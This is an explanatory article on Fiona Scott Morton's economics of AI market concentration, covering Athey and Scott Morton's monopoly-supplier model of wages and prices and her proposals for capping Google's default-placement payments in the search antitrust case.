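# Fiona Scott Morton on competition and market power in artificial intelligence

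## Who is Fiona Scott Morton, and why does she fear that AI markets will concentrate?

Fiona Scott Morton (born 1967) is an American economist who studies competition between firms and the laws meant to protect it. She is a professor at the Yale School of Management, teaches antitrust at Yale Law School and directs the Thurman Arnold Project, a Yale programme on competition policy. In 2011 and 2012 she was chief economist of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and she is a Senior Fellow at Bruegel, an economic policy think tank in Brussels. Her articles for ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, range from drug pricing to app stores, and several now deal with AI. In those, she fears that the AI market, which has several strong competitors, could soon be dominated by one firm, most likely Google, that already owns the channels through which people reach new software.

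She has also worked as a paid consultant for Apple and Amazon, and in 2020 the magazine *The American Prospect* reported that she had not disclosed those contracts. Two fellows of her Yale project resigned. She answered that she works for companies she is comfortable "are not breaking the law". The matter came up again in July 2023, when the European Commission named her chief economist of its competition department. Four political groups in the European Parliament asked the Commission to reconsider, citing conflicts of interest and the fact that she was not an EU citizen, and President Emmanuel Macron of France asked whether no European researcher could do the job. Thirty-nine economists, including Olivier Blanchard and the Nobel laureate Bengt Holmström, signed a statement supporting her. She withdrew eight days after the announcement, citing in her letter the controversy over choosing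 a non-European. In her writing on AI since then, she has called for tighter rules on Google and on her former client Apple.

### The AI stack and some terms

Economists who study competition in AI usually begin with the "AI stack", the layers that make up an AI product. MIT economist Catherine Tucker describes four of them in Analysis Group's *Competition and the AI Stack* (2026). Chips, from makers such as Nvidia, are at the bottom. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services rent out computing power that runs on those chips. Foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many uses, run in the cloud, and the applications people use sit on top. Data and distribution cut across these layers. Distribution is how a product reaches users, for example as a preset app on a phone or a button inside a word processor.

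A firm has market power if it can keep its prices above, or its quality below, what competition would allow. It can gain or keep that power through foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete. A foreclosed rival can fail even if its product is better. Tipping is the point after which a market moves to one dominant firm and is hard to reopen to competition. Scott Morton's most frequent example is web search.

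American antitrust law mostly judges conduct by consumer welfare, roughly what buyers gain or lose in price, quality, choice and new products. In their work on AI, Scott Morton and Susan Athey, a Stanford economist who studies technology, use a broader measure, the real income of a whole country. It counts the wages lost by people whom AI displaces as well as the prices shoppers pay.

### Where she sees bottlenecks

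*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) contains the fullest list of her worries. Most of the paper is a mathematical model of how a monopoly supplier of AI would affect prices and wages. The introduction gives reasons to take seriously the possibility that such a monopoly could emerge.

In chips, the reason is Nvidia's dominance in advanced processors. In foundation models, it is the small number of providers on which many downstream businesses depend, such as search engines, language tutors, writing assistants and customer service platforms. A company that sells language lessons built on another company's model has few alternatives if the provider raises its price. Data is a problem where incumbents hold it. An office assistant is of little use without access to the user's mailbox, calendar and shared files, and the companies that sell the mail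 and file software can decide which assistants get that access. Distribution raises the same difficulty, since incumbents with substantial market power control many of the phone operating systems, office programs and online platforms through which an AI product would reach its users.

Athey and Scott Morton think the danger of foreclosure is greatest where these roles overlap. A firm that owns a channel and also sells AI through it has a reason to make rivals' products work badly there, and so does a firm that holds proprietary data its rivals need. They add that one bottleneck can be enough to keep final prices high. If five companies compete fiercely to sell models but all must buy chips from the same supplier, much of the savings from their competition can go to the supplier's margin.

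These are only possible causes of concentration. The introduction gives examples of concentration but no market shares, profit margins or measures of how hard it is to switch supplier. It leaves open where bottlenecks are likely and how prices at each layer affect what the end user pays. It also describes forces that could work against concentration. Open models, which anyone can download and run, might hold down incumbents' prices, and so might new entrants and fast followers. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, as an example of how hard it is to stop others from catching up.

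She says less about computing power, talent and the cloud. The 2025 paper treats computing power and talent mainly as national assets that could improve a country's bargaining position with foreign AI suppliers, and it hardly mentions cloud computing. Her 2026 paper for Bruegel mentions the cloud as the place where a cheap phone can send work it cannot do itself, and as one term of a deal between Google and Apple. Neither paper examines the cloud companies' own power over AI developers.

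Others treat that as a central question. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, says European authorities are particularly focused on AI developers' dealings with the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud providers. These companies sell developers the computing power for training and also operate at other levels of the AI business. In December 2025 Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned that three companies control two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). If he is right, her account is least detailed on one of the most concentrated levels of the AI business.

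### How a competitive market could tip

Scott Morton makes her argument about tipping in the Bruegel paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026). She first grants that competition among AI services today is arguably more robust than competition in search was when Google first signed exclusive contracts. Google then faced Yahoo and Bing, while today's AI competitors include Google's Gemini, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. But she worries about how fast this could change.

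The mechanism is a feedback loop that starts with Google's huge number of users, many of whom come across its assistant because it is already on their phones. Most people single-home, or carry only one phone, so whoever controls the operating system can influence how well rival assistants work for them. Google can learn from each conversation, and she lists three places where it could apply what it learns: the way a finished model behaves in use, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and pre-training (the first and largest round of training). A better assistant then draws more users, who supply more conversations. Rivals that Google shuts out miss those conversations and fall behind.

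Money speeds up the loop. She writes that Google may find it easier than its younger rivals to deal with financial constraints and the problem of making money from an assistant. Its very profitable search business can fund a loss-making product for years, whereas a start-up has to keep persuading investors to fund one.

The best evidence for this argument comes from search, where an American court found in 2024 that Google's distribution contracts had deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. Conversations may not improve a model as much as queries improve a search engine, and the paper does not measure whether they do. A click on a search result is a fairly clear sign that the result was useful, but a conversation with an assistant often just stops, and the developer has to guess whether the user left satisfied. Scott Morton writes conditionally throughout, saying that Google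 "may learn" and that the market "may tip".

The loop helps whichever company has the most users, whether or not that is Google, and OpenAI gathered an enormous audience for ChatGPT without owning a phone operating system. In a poll of prominent economists by the University of Chicago's Clark Center, William Nordhaus of Yale pointed to AI's low entry costs and to the "code red" that Google declared in response to new competition. If learning from users were all that mattered, one might worry about OpenAI at least as much as about Google. So Scott Morton's case against Google in particular rests mostly on distribution, and on the claim that the coming generation of assistants, which read the screen and act inside other apps, will need a kind of access that ChatGPT never needed as an ordinary app.

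A person with one phone can keep three chatbots on it, so single-homing on phones doesn't imply single-homing on assistants. Scott Morton accepts that users can install a rival's app, but thinks such an app will lose if it cannot do the most useful things. Athey has drawn a different conclusion from the same obstacle. According to *The next battleground in antitrust?*, from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), she said in 2025 that the odds of a new entrant in mobile devices were as high as at any time in 15 years, because AI upstarts find it so hard to get their technology out. On that view, restricting rivals' access to existing phones also gives them a reason to develop a new kind of phone, though doing so is slow and very expensive.

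### Korinek and Vipra: the cost of training

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Jai Vipra, a researcher on AI governance, have a similar worry, based on the cost of making a model. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) observed that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, in which one producer can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described fierce competition among the leading firms, but also economies of scale and scope that may concentrate the market in future. Economies of scale mean that the cost per unit falls as output grows. Economies of scope mean that one firm can make several products together for less than separate firms could, as when the same trained model powers a chatbot, a coding tool and a translation service.

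Some invented numbers show the force of this. Suppose training a model costs \$1 billion and answering one question costs a cent. If a firm answers $q$ questions, its average cost per answer in dollars is

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{q} + 0.01$$

The average cost per question is 2 cents for a firm that answers 100 billion questions and 11 cents for one that answers 10 billion. The larger firm can profitably charge 5 cents, a price that would put the smaller one out of business, even if neither firm learns anything from its users.

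The cost of training has also been growing. *Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article on the same research, reports that the compute used for frontier models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years, and projects that this trend will last at least another three to five years. Three more years at that rate would multiply the compute by about 69, though cost would rise more slowly because computing gets cheaper. The article adds that high-quality public text is running short, which makes private data more valuable, and that few people have the skill to build these systems.

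Tucker, who was the discussant for Athey and Scott Morton's paper, observes in the Technology Policy Institute podcast *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Competition Policy with Catherine Tucker* that AI differs from most digital goods because each use costs the supplier a significant amount. Chatbot providers limit heavier users for this reason. If an answer costs 20 cents instead of one, the two firms' average costs become 21 and 30 cents. The small firm is then about 40 percent more expensive, where before it was more than five times as expensive, and a somewhat better product might make up the difference. But expensive answers also support Scott Morton's argument in another way, because if every new user costs money before bringing any in, the race for users favours the firm with the most funds.

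The two accounts differ most in what would help. If the danger is that gatekeepers shut rivals out, a regulator can order them to provide access, which is the remedy Scott Morton favours. But if the danger is the cost of training, as Korinek and Vipra argue, the field might still shrink to one or two firms even if rivals had full access to every phone. That problem would be worst at the frontier, where each new model costs the most to train.

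### Reasons to doubt that one firm will win

Sceptics can start with data, which may be a weaker barrier than it looks. Tucker's remark that digital goods are non-rival applies to data too, since one company's use of a web page leaves just as much of it for the next company. This removes much of the worry about ordinary training text. It does less to address the worry about a person's mailbox, or a two-year record of conversations with one assistant, because competitors can't collect those from the open web. CERRE made a similar distinction in mid-2025. It thought sustained and intense competition was possible, partly because of open models, but it named a user's own usage history as a potential chokepoint that might need targeted regulation. A rule that lets people take their history with them would be a fairly modest fix, if it worked.

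The current market also gives the sceptics some support. In December 2026 three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest public models, and none is clearly ahead of the other two. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind. Buyers who can accept slightly older technology therefore have an alternative, which limits what the leaders can charge for all but their newest models, though less so for work that requires the best model.

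None of this settles whether the market could tip later. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets*, the economist Reiko Aoki (2026) finds network effects and economies of scale at every level of the AI stack and proposes judging such markets on a dashboard of six measures: how much firms innovate, how mobile their market positions are, whether newcomers can enter and grow, how easily customers can switch, who has access to the most important inputs, and how much market power firms already hold. AI in late 2026 would score well on innovation and probably on mobility. Access to inputs looks much worse, given Wheeler's figure for compute. Scott Morton is in effect focusing on the later measures in this list, while many of her critics focus on the earlier ones.

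Another objection is that ordinary antitrust law can deal with any abuse once it happens, and that little has happened yet. Several economists argued roughly this in a second poll, the Clark Center's *Regulating AI*. Richard Schmalensee of MIT saw "no obvious case" for antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale saw fierce competition among the three biggest and was not sure antitrust was needed at this point. Scott Morton replies that antitrust cases take many years while AI products change in months, so by the time a court rules there may be no rivals left to protect. Her reply is good only if the market really is close to tipping. Otherwise, early action restrains a firm over harm that never comes, and she concedes that it is unclear how, or even whether, Google will try to foreclose its rivals.

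Some market power may also be worth having. Frontier models cost a great deal to build, and investors pay for them in the hope of large profits. Athey and Scott Morton admit that restricting those profits too aggressively might reduce the incentive to innovate. In the Clark Center poll, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who favours antitrust action, noted that successful action would reduce the huge investments OpenAI is planning. Robert Shimer of the University of Chicago thought antitrust in such a new industry was more likely to stifle innovation. This objection is strongest against limits on what a firm may charge for a model that is better than the others. It is weak against opening phones to rival assistants, because the profits from blocking a rival reward ownership of the phone's operating system and do not pay for better research. Scott Morton has supported both kinds of measure, so the objection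 applies to only part of her programme.

### What economists expect, and how she voted

The Clark Center poll in which Nordhaus commented asked whether AI would worsen problems of market power in digital markets, whether it would open concentrated markets to newcomers, and whether AI itself would be concentrated among a handful of dominant players. The centre's summary, *Is AI Different?*, reports that its American and European panels broadly expect a concentrated industry in which firms hold a great deal of market power, but with room for entrants from outside the old digital markets. Scott Morton was not a panelist, but some of the comments come close to her reasoning. José Scheinkman of Columbia expected AI to benefit from some of the forces that concentrated search, and Darrell Duffie of Stanford expected significant scale economies from learning from user data. Schmalensee objected that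 there will be many AI markets and that it was too early to predict the structure of most of them.

Scott Morton did vote in *Regulating AI*. She disagreed, with a confidence of 5 out of 10, that antitrust investigations of the dominant AI firms would probably lead to substantially lower prices. Of the 38 economists who answered, 9 agreed, 19 were uncertain and 10 disagreed. But she strongly agreed, with a confidence of 8, that such investigations would probably promote competition and innovation. On that statement, 13 economists agreed, 18 were uncertain and 7 disagreed, and only Caroline Hoxby of Stanford also agreed strongly. Scott Morton was uncertain, with a confidence of 1, whether market deployment is a better way to assess AI's harms than slowing research down.

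She left no comment explaining her first two answers. They are consistent if she agrees with David Autor of MIT, who voted the same way on both questions and wrote that "the issue at stake is innovation, not price per se". They also fit her low opinion of antitrust cases as a quick remedy. Still, the vote is odd next to a paper that is entirely about the damage high AI prices can do.

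## What happens to workers and prices if one firm controls AI?

In that paper, Athey and Scott Morton study a country whose businesses must buy AI from a single foreign company. They find that the country can end up worse off than if AI had never arrived, even though AI makes its firms more productive. The workers whom AI displaces are most at risk, since they can lose when cheap AI arrives and again when its price rises. These results are purely theoretical and depend on certain assumptions, and the paper does not estimate how likely or how large the losses would be.

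### How the model works

The model economy has two sectors, and neither exports. Sector A makes a single good with skilled and unskilled workers. Sector B has many firms, each selling its own version of a product, and only these firms can use AI. They need both kinds of worker without AI but only skilled workers with it.

Everyone who loses a job in B finds another in A, so the model has no unemployment. But A now has more unskilled workers for each skilled one, so each extra unskilled worker adds less to output and the unskilled wage falls.

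Five quantities drive the results:

- $p_X$, the usage fee, is the price a firm in B pays for each unit of AI.
- $\varphi$, the access fee, is the fixed charge a firm pays the foreign supplier to use AI at all.
- $F$ is a fixed cost that each firm in B pays at home, such as a government licence. The money goes back to households.
- $\alpha$ is the share of their income that households spend on B's products.
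- $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch between B's products. If $\sigma$ is 3, a firm that raises its price by 1 percent loses about 3 percent of its sales.

The two fees do their damage in different ways. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit, and firms pass this on to shoppers. The access fee leaves the cost of a unit alone but forces each firm to earn more before it breaks even, so fewer firms survive. If national income is $Y$, the number of firms is

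$$N=\frac{\alpha Y}{\sigma\,(F+\varphi)}$$

An access fee equal to $F$ therefore halves the number of firms at a given income. Shoppers value variety, so they lose even if the remaining firms charge the same prices. Both fees also send money abroad.

Athey and Scott Morton contrast this with Dutch disease, the trouble a country can have after it finds oil or gas. A booming resource sector draws workers away from other jobs, which makes local services scarce and expensive. AI that replaces labour instead pushes workers out of their jobs, and wages fall in the jobs they move to. Athey and Scott Morton also question some optimistic growth models. Nordhaus had concluded that capital would eventually receive nearly all income, but that the little left for labour would still grow at a phenomenal rate. They ask whether workers gain from that growth if the things capital produces stay expensive.

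### Double harm

A higher price for a machine usually helps the workers it replaces, because some employers go back to hiring people. The authors call cases where this fails "double harm." In these cases, cheap AI first cuts the displaced workers' real wages (what their pay can buy), and a later price rise cuts them again.

In the main model this can happen because adoption is all or nothing. Once firms in B have switched to AI, a somewhat higher usage fee makes their products more expensive, shrinks national income and drives some firms out, but it doesn't lead any of them to rehire workers. The unskilled wage rises a little in money terms, because B contracts and releases skilled workers to A, where they make unskilled workers more productive. Double harm therefore requires prices to rise by more than the unskilled wage.

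The outcome depends on how easily skilled and unskilled workers can replace each other in A. If they are nearly interchangeable, the wage gain disappears and everyone's real wage falls. In that case, if half of spending goes to B, a fee increase equal to 10 percent of B's unit cost lowers real wages by about 5 percent. If A needs the two kinds of worker in fixed proportions, unskilled workers may be better off, because each skilled worker who arrives from B needs unskilled colleagues. The second harm is also unlikely if B takes only a small share of spending.

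The conditions that make one harm more likely make the other less likely. If workers in A were perfectly interchangeable, the second harm would be certain, but crowding would not lower the unskilled wage. If A needed workers in fixed proportions, crowding would hurt badly, but a later price rise might help. Both harms together are most plausible between these extremes, and the paper does not estimate where real economies lie.

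Double harm is harder to get in a simpler version of the model, where both goods trade at world prices and a higher AI price can shift work back towards people. It occurs only if B's mix of workers changes direction twice as AI gets cheaper. In the appendix's example, B employs one skilled worker for every three unskilled when it uses no AI, five for every two with moderate use, and one for every three again with heavy use. If only the first change happens, a higher AI price has its usual effect of helping the unskilled workers whom cheap AI has hurt.

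### How much of the gain the supplier can take

The paper compares a country's welfare, or real income, with AI ($W_{AI}$) and without it ($W_0$). The ratio is the product of three factors, for unit cost, variety and income:

$$\frac{W_{AI}}{W_0}=\left(\frac{m_0}{m_{AI}}\right)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{F}{F+\varphi}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}\left(\frac{Y_{AI}}{Y_0}\right)^{1+\frac{\alpha}{\sigma-1}}$$

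Here $m_0$ is the cost of making one unit in B without AI, and $m_{AI}$ is the cost with AI, including the usage fee. Income has an exponent above 1 because a richer country can both buy more and support more firms. Athey and Scott Morton left this exponent out of their first draft, dated September 2025, though their formulas for the number of firms and the price index implied it. The revised draft includes it.

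How high can the fees go? A firm will accept them only if it could not do better by declining AI while its rivals adopt. An adopter just breaks even, so its profit before fixed costs is $F+\varphi$. A firm that declines pays no access fee and produces at a unit cost of $m_{dev}$, the cost of the old method at the new wages. Buyers respond to its price, so its profit before fixed costs is

$$(F+\varphi)\left(\frac{m_{AI}}{m_{dev}}\right)^{\sigma-1}$$

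Declining pays if this is more than $F$. The highest fees that firms will accept, which the authors call the adoption frontier, therefore satisfy

$$m_{AI}=m_{dev}\left(\frac{F}{F+\varphi}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

If we put this into the welfare ratio, the access fee cancels out, and the cost and variety factors together reduce to

$$\left(\frac{m_0}{m_{dev}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The amount of labour the AI saves no longer directly affects prices, because the supplier's fees absorb the whole direct saving, however good the technology is. Shoppers gain only to the extent that $m_{dev}$ is below $m_0$, which happens only because the old method's workers now earn less.

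The numbers in this example are invented to give a sense of scale, and a full solution would determine wages and income rather than assume them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\sigma$ is 3, the old method costs 10 percent less at the new wages, and income falls to 92 percent of its old level. The cost and variety factors together come to about 1.05 and the income factor to about 0.90, so welfare is about 0.95, or 5 percent lower than without AI. (Without the exponent on income, the answer would be 0.97.) With these values for $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and $m_{dev}$, AI makes the country poorer whenever income falls by more than about 4 percent.

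If AI halves the old unit cost, the supplier charges no access fee and income does not change, welfare rises by about 41 percent, to 1.41. Monopoly fees alone would reduce that to 1.05, which is most of the difference between the two cases. The assumed fall in income accounts for the rest.

The supplier doesn't always go to the frontier. If higher fees reduce the income that customers spend by enough, the supplier does better by stopping earlier. The authors prove that the supplier goes to the frontier when workers in A are sufficiently interchangeable, and they give conditions for other cases.

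### Why a cap on one fee may not help

The same numbers show what happens if a regulator limits only one of the fees. Suppose also that each unit made with AI needs skilled labour costing 0.30, where the old unit cost is 1. The table shows three points on the frontier, with wages and income fixed.

| Access fee | Highest usage fee | Unit cost | Number of firms | Price index for B, counting variety | Supplier's revenue, share of national income |
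|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 | 22% |
| equal to $F$ | 0.34 | 0.64 | 50 | 0.90 | 26% |
| three times $F$ | 0.15 | 0.45 | 25 | 0.90 | 24% |

Without regulation, the supplier would choose fees close to those in the middle row. If the government caps the usage fee at 0.15, the supplier can raise the access fee to three times $F$ and lose little revenue. Products get cheaper, but three-quarters of the firms that could exist without an access fee disappear, and shoppers are no better off. If the government bans access fees instead, the supplier moves to the top row, and shoppers again gain nothing. Combining the cap with the ban would halve the price index and cut the supplier's revenue to 11 percent of income.

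A textbook monopolist that can charge both a usage fee and a fixed fee instead keeps the usage fee low and collects its profit through the fixed fee, which doesn't distort anything as long as the number of customers stays the same. In this model the fixed fee drives customers out of business, so both fees do harm and a government has to restrain both.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

The results depend heavily on the assumption of a single supplier, but today's market has several, as well as free open-weight models. The formula can account for open models by assuming that a firm that declines the leader's AI uses an open model instead of the old method. If the open model cuts the unit cost to 0.6 of its old level, the cost and variety factors come to 1.29 instead of 1.05, and income would have to fall by about 18 percent before the country was worse off. A leading supplier can charge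 only for its advantage over the next best AI, so the extreme results are unlikely while good alternatives exist.

The assumption that businesses adopt AI completely or not at all is also too strong for most of them. A company may automate its customer emails but keep people on the phones, and it might keep more of them if AI became more expensive. The more firms adjust in this way, the more a high AI price protects jobs, and the weaker the case for double harm.

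Using a model calibrated to data, Firooz (2026) predicts that industry concentration is likely to fall as AI adoption rises above its current level, because new and smaller adopters take market share from incumbents. This is compatible with the claim that AI pricing will leave fewer firms in an industry, since a large access fee would keep those smaller adopters out. It therefore matters a good deal whether AI suppliers charge such fees. A business that pays only for what it uses faces no access fee of this kind, though it may spend heavily on adapting its systems.

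Athey and Scott Morton also leave out the supplier's costs. They count all its revenue as profit, as if each additional use of AI were free to supply. Tucker observes that each use costs a significant amount, which suggests that even perfect competition would leave a substantial usage fee, so the 41 percent gain is best read as an upper limit for that example.

The model's accounting also has a gap. Neither sector exports, so it is unclear what the country gives the foreign supplier in return for AI. Household spending has to cover wages, licence fees and the AI bill, but the paper sets it equal to household income, which it defines as wages and licence fees only. Both can be true only if the AI bill is zero. One fix would be to pay the supplier in goods from sector A, which would raise demand for workers there. The welfare ratio and the adoption frontier do not depend on this part of the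 accounting, but the wage results do, so they would need reworking.

Finally, the model takes the technology as given, so it leaves out the possibility that lower profits would delay better AI. This omission matters less in the model's worst cases, where AI at monopoly prices makes a country poorer, because that country would lose nothing if the AI were never invented. It matters more where the country gains from AI even at monopoly prices. It also matters more for a price cap in the United States, which might change what a global company spends on research, than for a cap in one small country, which would hardly change it.

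### What changes for the United States

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American, so much of what American businesses pay for AI stays in the country. If the profits from those payments brought income in the example back to its old level, welfare would be 1.05 instead of 0.95, and the country as a whole would gain from AI.

A displaced worker who owns no shares in AI companies could still lose. If her wage fell by 15 percent, the small fall in prices would leave her real wage about 10 percent lower. Athey and Scott Morton therefore suggest that their model, which assumes a foreign supplier, can also approximate a country where AI profits go to relatively few people. They add that concentrated ownership, even by domestic firms, may give the owners more political power and make them harder to tax. For Americans, then, the risk the model describes is mostly about how income is distributed,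 while the risk of national loss applies better to countries that produce little AI.

### Should a responsible AI company charge less?

Some AI companies say they want to benefit society as well as their investors. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), Nils Lehr of the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo of Yale work out what prices such a company should set if it had a monopoly. Restrepo also commented on Athey and Scott Morton's paper and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

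They start from Lerner's rule, the standard formula for a monopolist's price, and add a term $\mathcal{M}$ for the company's motives:

$$\frac{P-MC}{P}=\frac{\mathcal{M}}{\varepsilon}$$

$P$ is the price, $MC$ is the cost of supplying one more unit, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly demand responds to price. A company that cares only about profit has $\mathcal{M}=1$. Concern for overall welfare lowers $\mathcal{M}$ towards zero, and concern about disrupting people's jobs raises it. If a unit costs \$1 to supply and $\varepsilon$ is 3, the profit-maximising price is \$1.50. The company would charge \$1.20 with $\mathcal{M}=0.5$ and \$2 with $\mathcal{M}=1.5$.

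Lehr and Restrepo applied the rule to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI could do the work in each at half the cost of a person. A company that values profit and welfare should price closer to cost in every occupation, because the efficiency gains far outweigh the distributional losses. A company that values profit and stable jobs, but not broader welfare, should at first charge even more than an ordinary monopolist. The reason for charging more fades as workers move to other jobs. A company that gives welfare and stability equal weight should start near the monopoly price and lower its price over time.

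In both papers, cheap AI is better for a country overall, but the papers differ on how high prices affect workers. Lehr and Restrepo treat AI's output as a perfect substitute for a worker's, so a higher price for AI also raises the wages of workers who compete with it. In their model, a monopolist's high price already protects workers, at consumers' expense. In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a high price brings back no jobs unless it is so high that firms stop using AI altogether. The disagreement is about whether employers would rehire people as AI became more expensive, which economists could measure.

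Lehr and Restrepo argue against taxing AI because a monopolist already sells too little of it. Their argument leaves out a reason for a country that imports AI to tax it. At Athey and Scott Morton's frontier, firms already pay the most they are willing to pay, so a tax on each unit would have to come out of the foreign supplier's fee, and the importing country would keep the revenue.

### What governments could do

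Athey and Scott Morton conclude that a country gains broadly from AI only if the price of AI falls along with costs and displaced workers find productive work elsewhere. The price could fall through competition or through regulation of both fees. For the workers, they suggest education and training, subsidies that raise productivity in the jobs people move into, and more public spending on teaching, nursing and care. The public spending directly addresses the cause of the wage losses in the model, which is that too many people crowd into a sector with too little for them to do.

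Price regulation would be harder in practice than in the model. A real supplier can charge through subscriptions, minimum commitments and bundles as well as the model's two simple fees, and a regulator would have to track them all. Competition, where possible, avoids that problem. But the authors note that global suppliers may not all invest in adapting their products to small countries, so a small country can have only one serious seller even when several compete worldwide.

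They also want countries to protect their bargaining position. A government might use its control over data or access to its financial system as leverage with foreign suppliers. It might also be worth preserving some domestic skills, because a country that loses the ability to do the work without AI has a worse fallback. In the model, this raises $m_{dev}$ and lets the supplier charge higher fees. A hostile government that gained control of the supplier might even try to weaken the country's industries.

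## What does she want American courts and states to do?

Scott Morton wants American courts to limit what Google can pay to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so that other companies, including AI companies, can bid for those positions. She has argued for this in a series of ProMarket articles about *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department's lawsuit over Google's search monopoly. In another article, she argues that states can help AI companies slow down together without waiting for the federal government.

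### What the court found about Google

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search. Google had relied on paying phone makers, carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Apple got the highest rate, 36 percent of the search revenue its users brought in. AdExchanger's *Judge Mehta's Remedies For Google's Search Monopoly Won't Cure What Ails Publishers* puts the payment to Apple at an estimated \$20 billion in 2022. Google's contracts also required Android phone makers to preinstall its search tools if they wanted its app store.

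These deals matter because most people keep whatever search engine their phone comes with. The Department of Justice (2024) quoted trial testimony saying so in its closing slides. The witnesses came from Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and Neeva, all competitors of Google, but Google's own spending supports their testimony, since it would have had little reason to pay Apple billions for a default that most users changed.

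Without defaults, rivals got fewer of the queries they needed to improve and had less reason to invest. Mikhail Parakhin of Microsoft testified that his company could not spend more on improving its search engine, Bing, until it had a deal with Apple. Courthouse News reported that Apple declined because of its deal with Google. Critics doubt the harm was so great. Manne (2025), in *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case*, wrote that Google had "purportedly" gained an insurmountable advantage this way.

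### The warning about AI on Apple devices

Scott Morton was already worried that Google would do the same with AI. In 2024, days before closing arguments, she and the lawyer David Dinielli argued in ProMarket that landmark antitrust cases had cleared the way for the next "frontier technology". Many people credit the government's 1998 case against Microsoft, for example, with leaving room for Google to grow when it was a young search company.

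Google was then reportedly in talks to put its AI tool on Apple devices. Dinielli and Scott Morton thought such a deal would entrench Google's search monopoly and let it steer the development of consumer AI, and they proposed steps the government could take immediately to prevent this. Apple and Google have since reached an agreement on Google's Gemini models, but it is too early to say whether Google will steer consumer AI as a result.

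### The case for a cap

The Justice Department asked Mehta to ban the payments. During the remedies trial in 2025, Mozilla, Motorola and other partners told him that a ban would hurt them, and he wondered whether it was acceptable to harm the phone and browser markets to fix the search market. Scott Morton and Heidhues (2025), in *Google Search's Exclusivity Payments Must Be Capped*, replied that the partners would lose only in the short run.

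They reason that Google pays its partners little compared with what competing search engines would pay, because it has to offer only slightly more than the next best bidder to win a default. To use invented numbers, suppose the searches on one company's phones are worth \$100 million a year to Google but only \$30 million to its one weak rival. Google can then win with a little over \$30 million. If several strong search engines could each earn \$80 million from the same phones, they would bid the price up towards \$80 million, and the phone maker could use some of that money to lower its prices. The cap is meant to get partners through the difficult period before strong rivals exist.

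Under the 2025 proposal, Google could not sign contracts that required exclusive, default or preferential placement. If a partner chose to favour Google anyway, Google could share revenue from at most half of that partner's users, picked at random, and could give the partner at most 40 percent of that revenue. Partners could drop Google at any time. Smaller search engines could buy defaults and exclusivity, because they have so little of the market.

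Some partners wanted exemptions. Motorola suggested exempting phone makers that together have less than 30 percent of the market, but Scott Morton and Heidhues thought this would probably cover every maker except Apple. Mozilla suggested exempting independent browser developers, which would have let Google pay OpenAI for placement in the browser OpenAI was then building.

They wanted the cap to start quickly because they feared that after a long delay the market would already have tipped and a rival's deal would be worth little. The cap would last five years, with a review after three, when the court could end it if rivals had passed half the market. Scott Morton disclosed that she was an expert for British advertisers seeking damages from Google and had consulted within the previous three years for Microsoft, which owns Bing.

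### What Mehta ordered

In September 2025 Mehta refused to ban the payments or to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which the Justice Department had also requested. Google may keep paying for defaults but not for exclusivity. AdExchanger quotes an observer who expected this to change little, because Apple's deal already let users pick another search engine. Google must also share some search data with "qualified competitors", under a technical committee that helps oversee the remedy. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* is optimistic about this part and argues that it gives Google less control over implementation than European rules do.

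Generative AI was a large part of Mehta's reasoning. He thought the new AI companies had the money and technology to challenge Google in a way older search companies had not. He admitted how uncertain this was, writing that the case asked him "to gaze into a crystal ball and look to the future", as Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* reports. At the closing hearing he had said he wanted to "kickstart" competitors, not to "kneecap" Google, according to PBS's *Google and Justice Department face off in climactic showdown in antitrust case*.

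Covering AI products in a court order was legally awkward because Mehta's 2024 ruling had not counted chatbots as part of the search market or found that Google had harmed competition in them. Tech Policy Press' *Reading the Tea Leaves* said he would need to find a close connection between chatbots and search to cover them. Tasneem Chipty, an economist who testified for the government, argued that Google could use generative AI to get around any order that dealt only with search. Mehta asked whether the risk was great when so few people went from the Gemini app to search. She answered that "those are numbers today", MLex reported.

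In the end he extended the ban on exclusive contracts to the Gemini app. Google can still pay a phone maker to preinstall Gemini or make it the default, though later terms limit default contracts to one year. The ban addresses part of what Dinielli and Scott Morton feared, because Google cannot pay a phone maker to keep other assistants off its phones. But Google can still outbid rivals for the default each year.

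### Pay for Half

The Justice Department and 35 states have appealed the remedy, and Google has appealed the finding that it broke the law. Cooper, Scott Morton and Jacobson have used the appeal to propose a revised cap they call "Pay for Half". They complain that nearly a year into a six-year remedy, no newcomer has taken a default from Google. Economists and other scholars proposed the cap to the appeals court in August 2026, according to MLex's *Economists, scholars propose 'pay for half' remedy* (2026).

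Google could buy the default on at most half of the devices in any product line and pay no more than 40 percent of the search revenue from those devices. The phone maker would have to assign the paid defaults at random, so that Google could not keep the customers who bring in the most advertising money. This proposal is less strict than the 2025 version, which would have banned Google from buying defaults at all.

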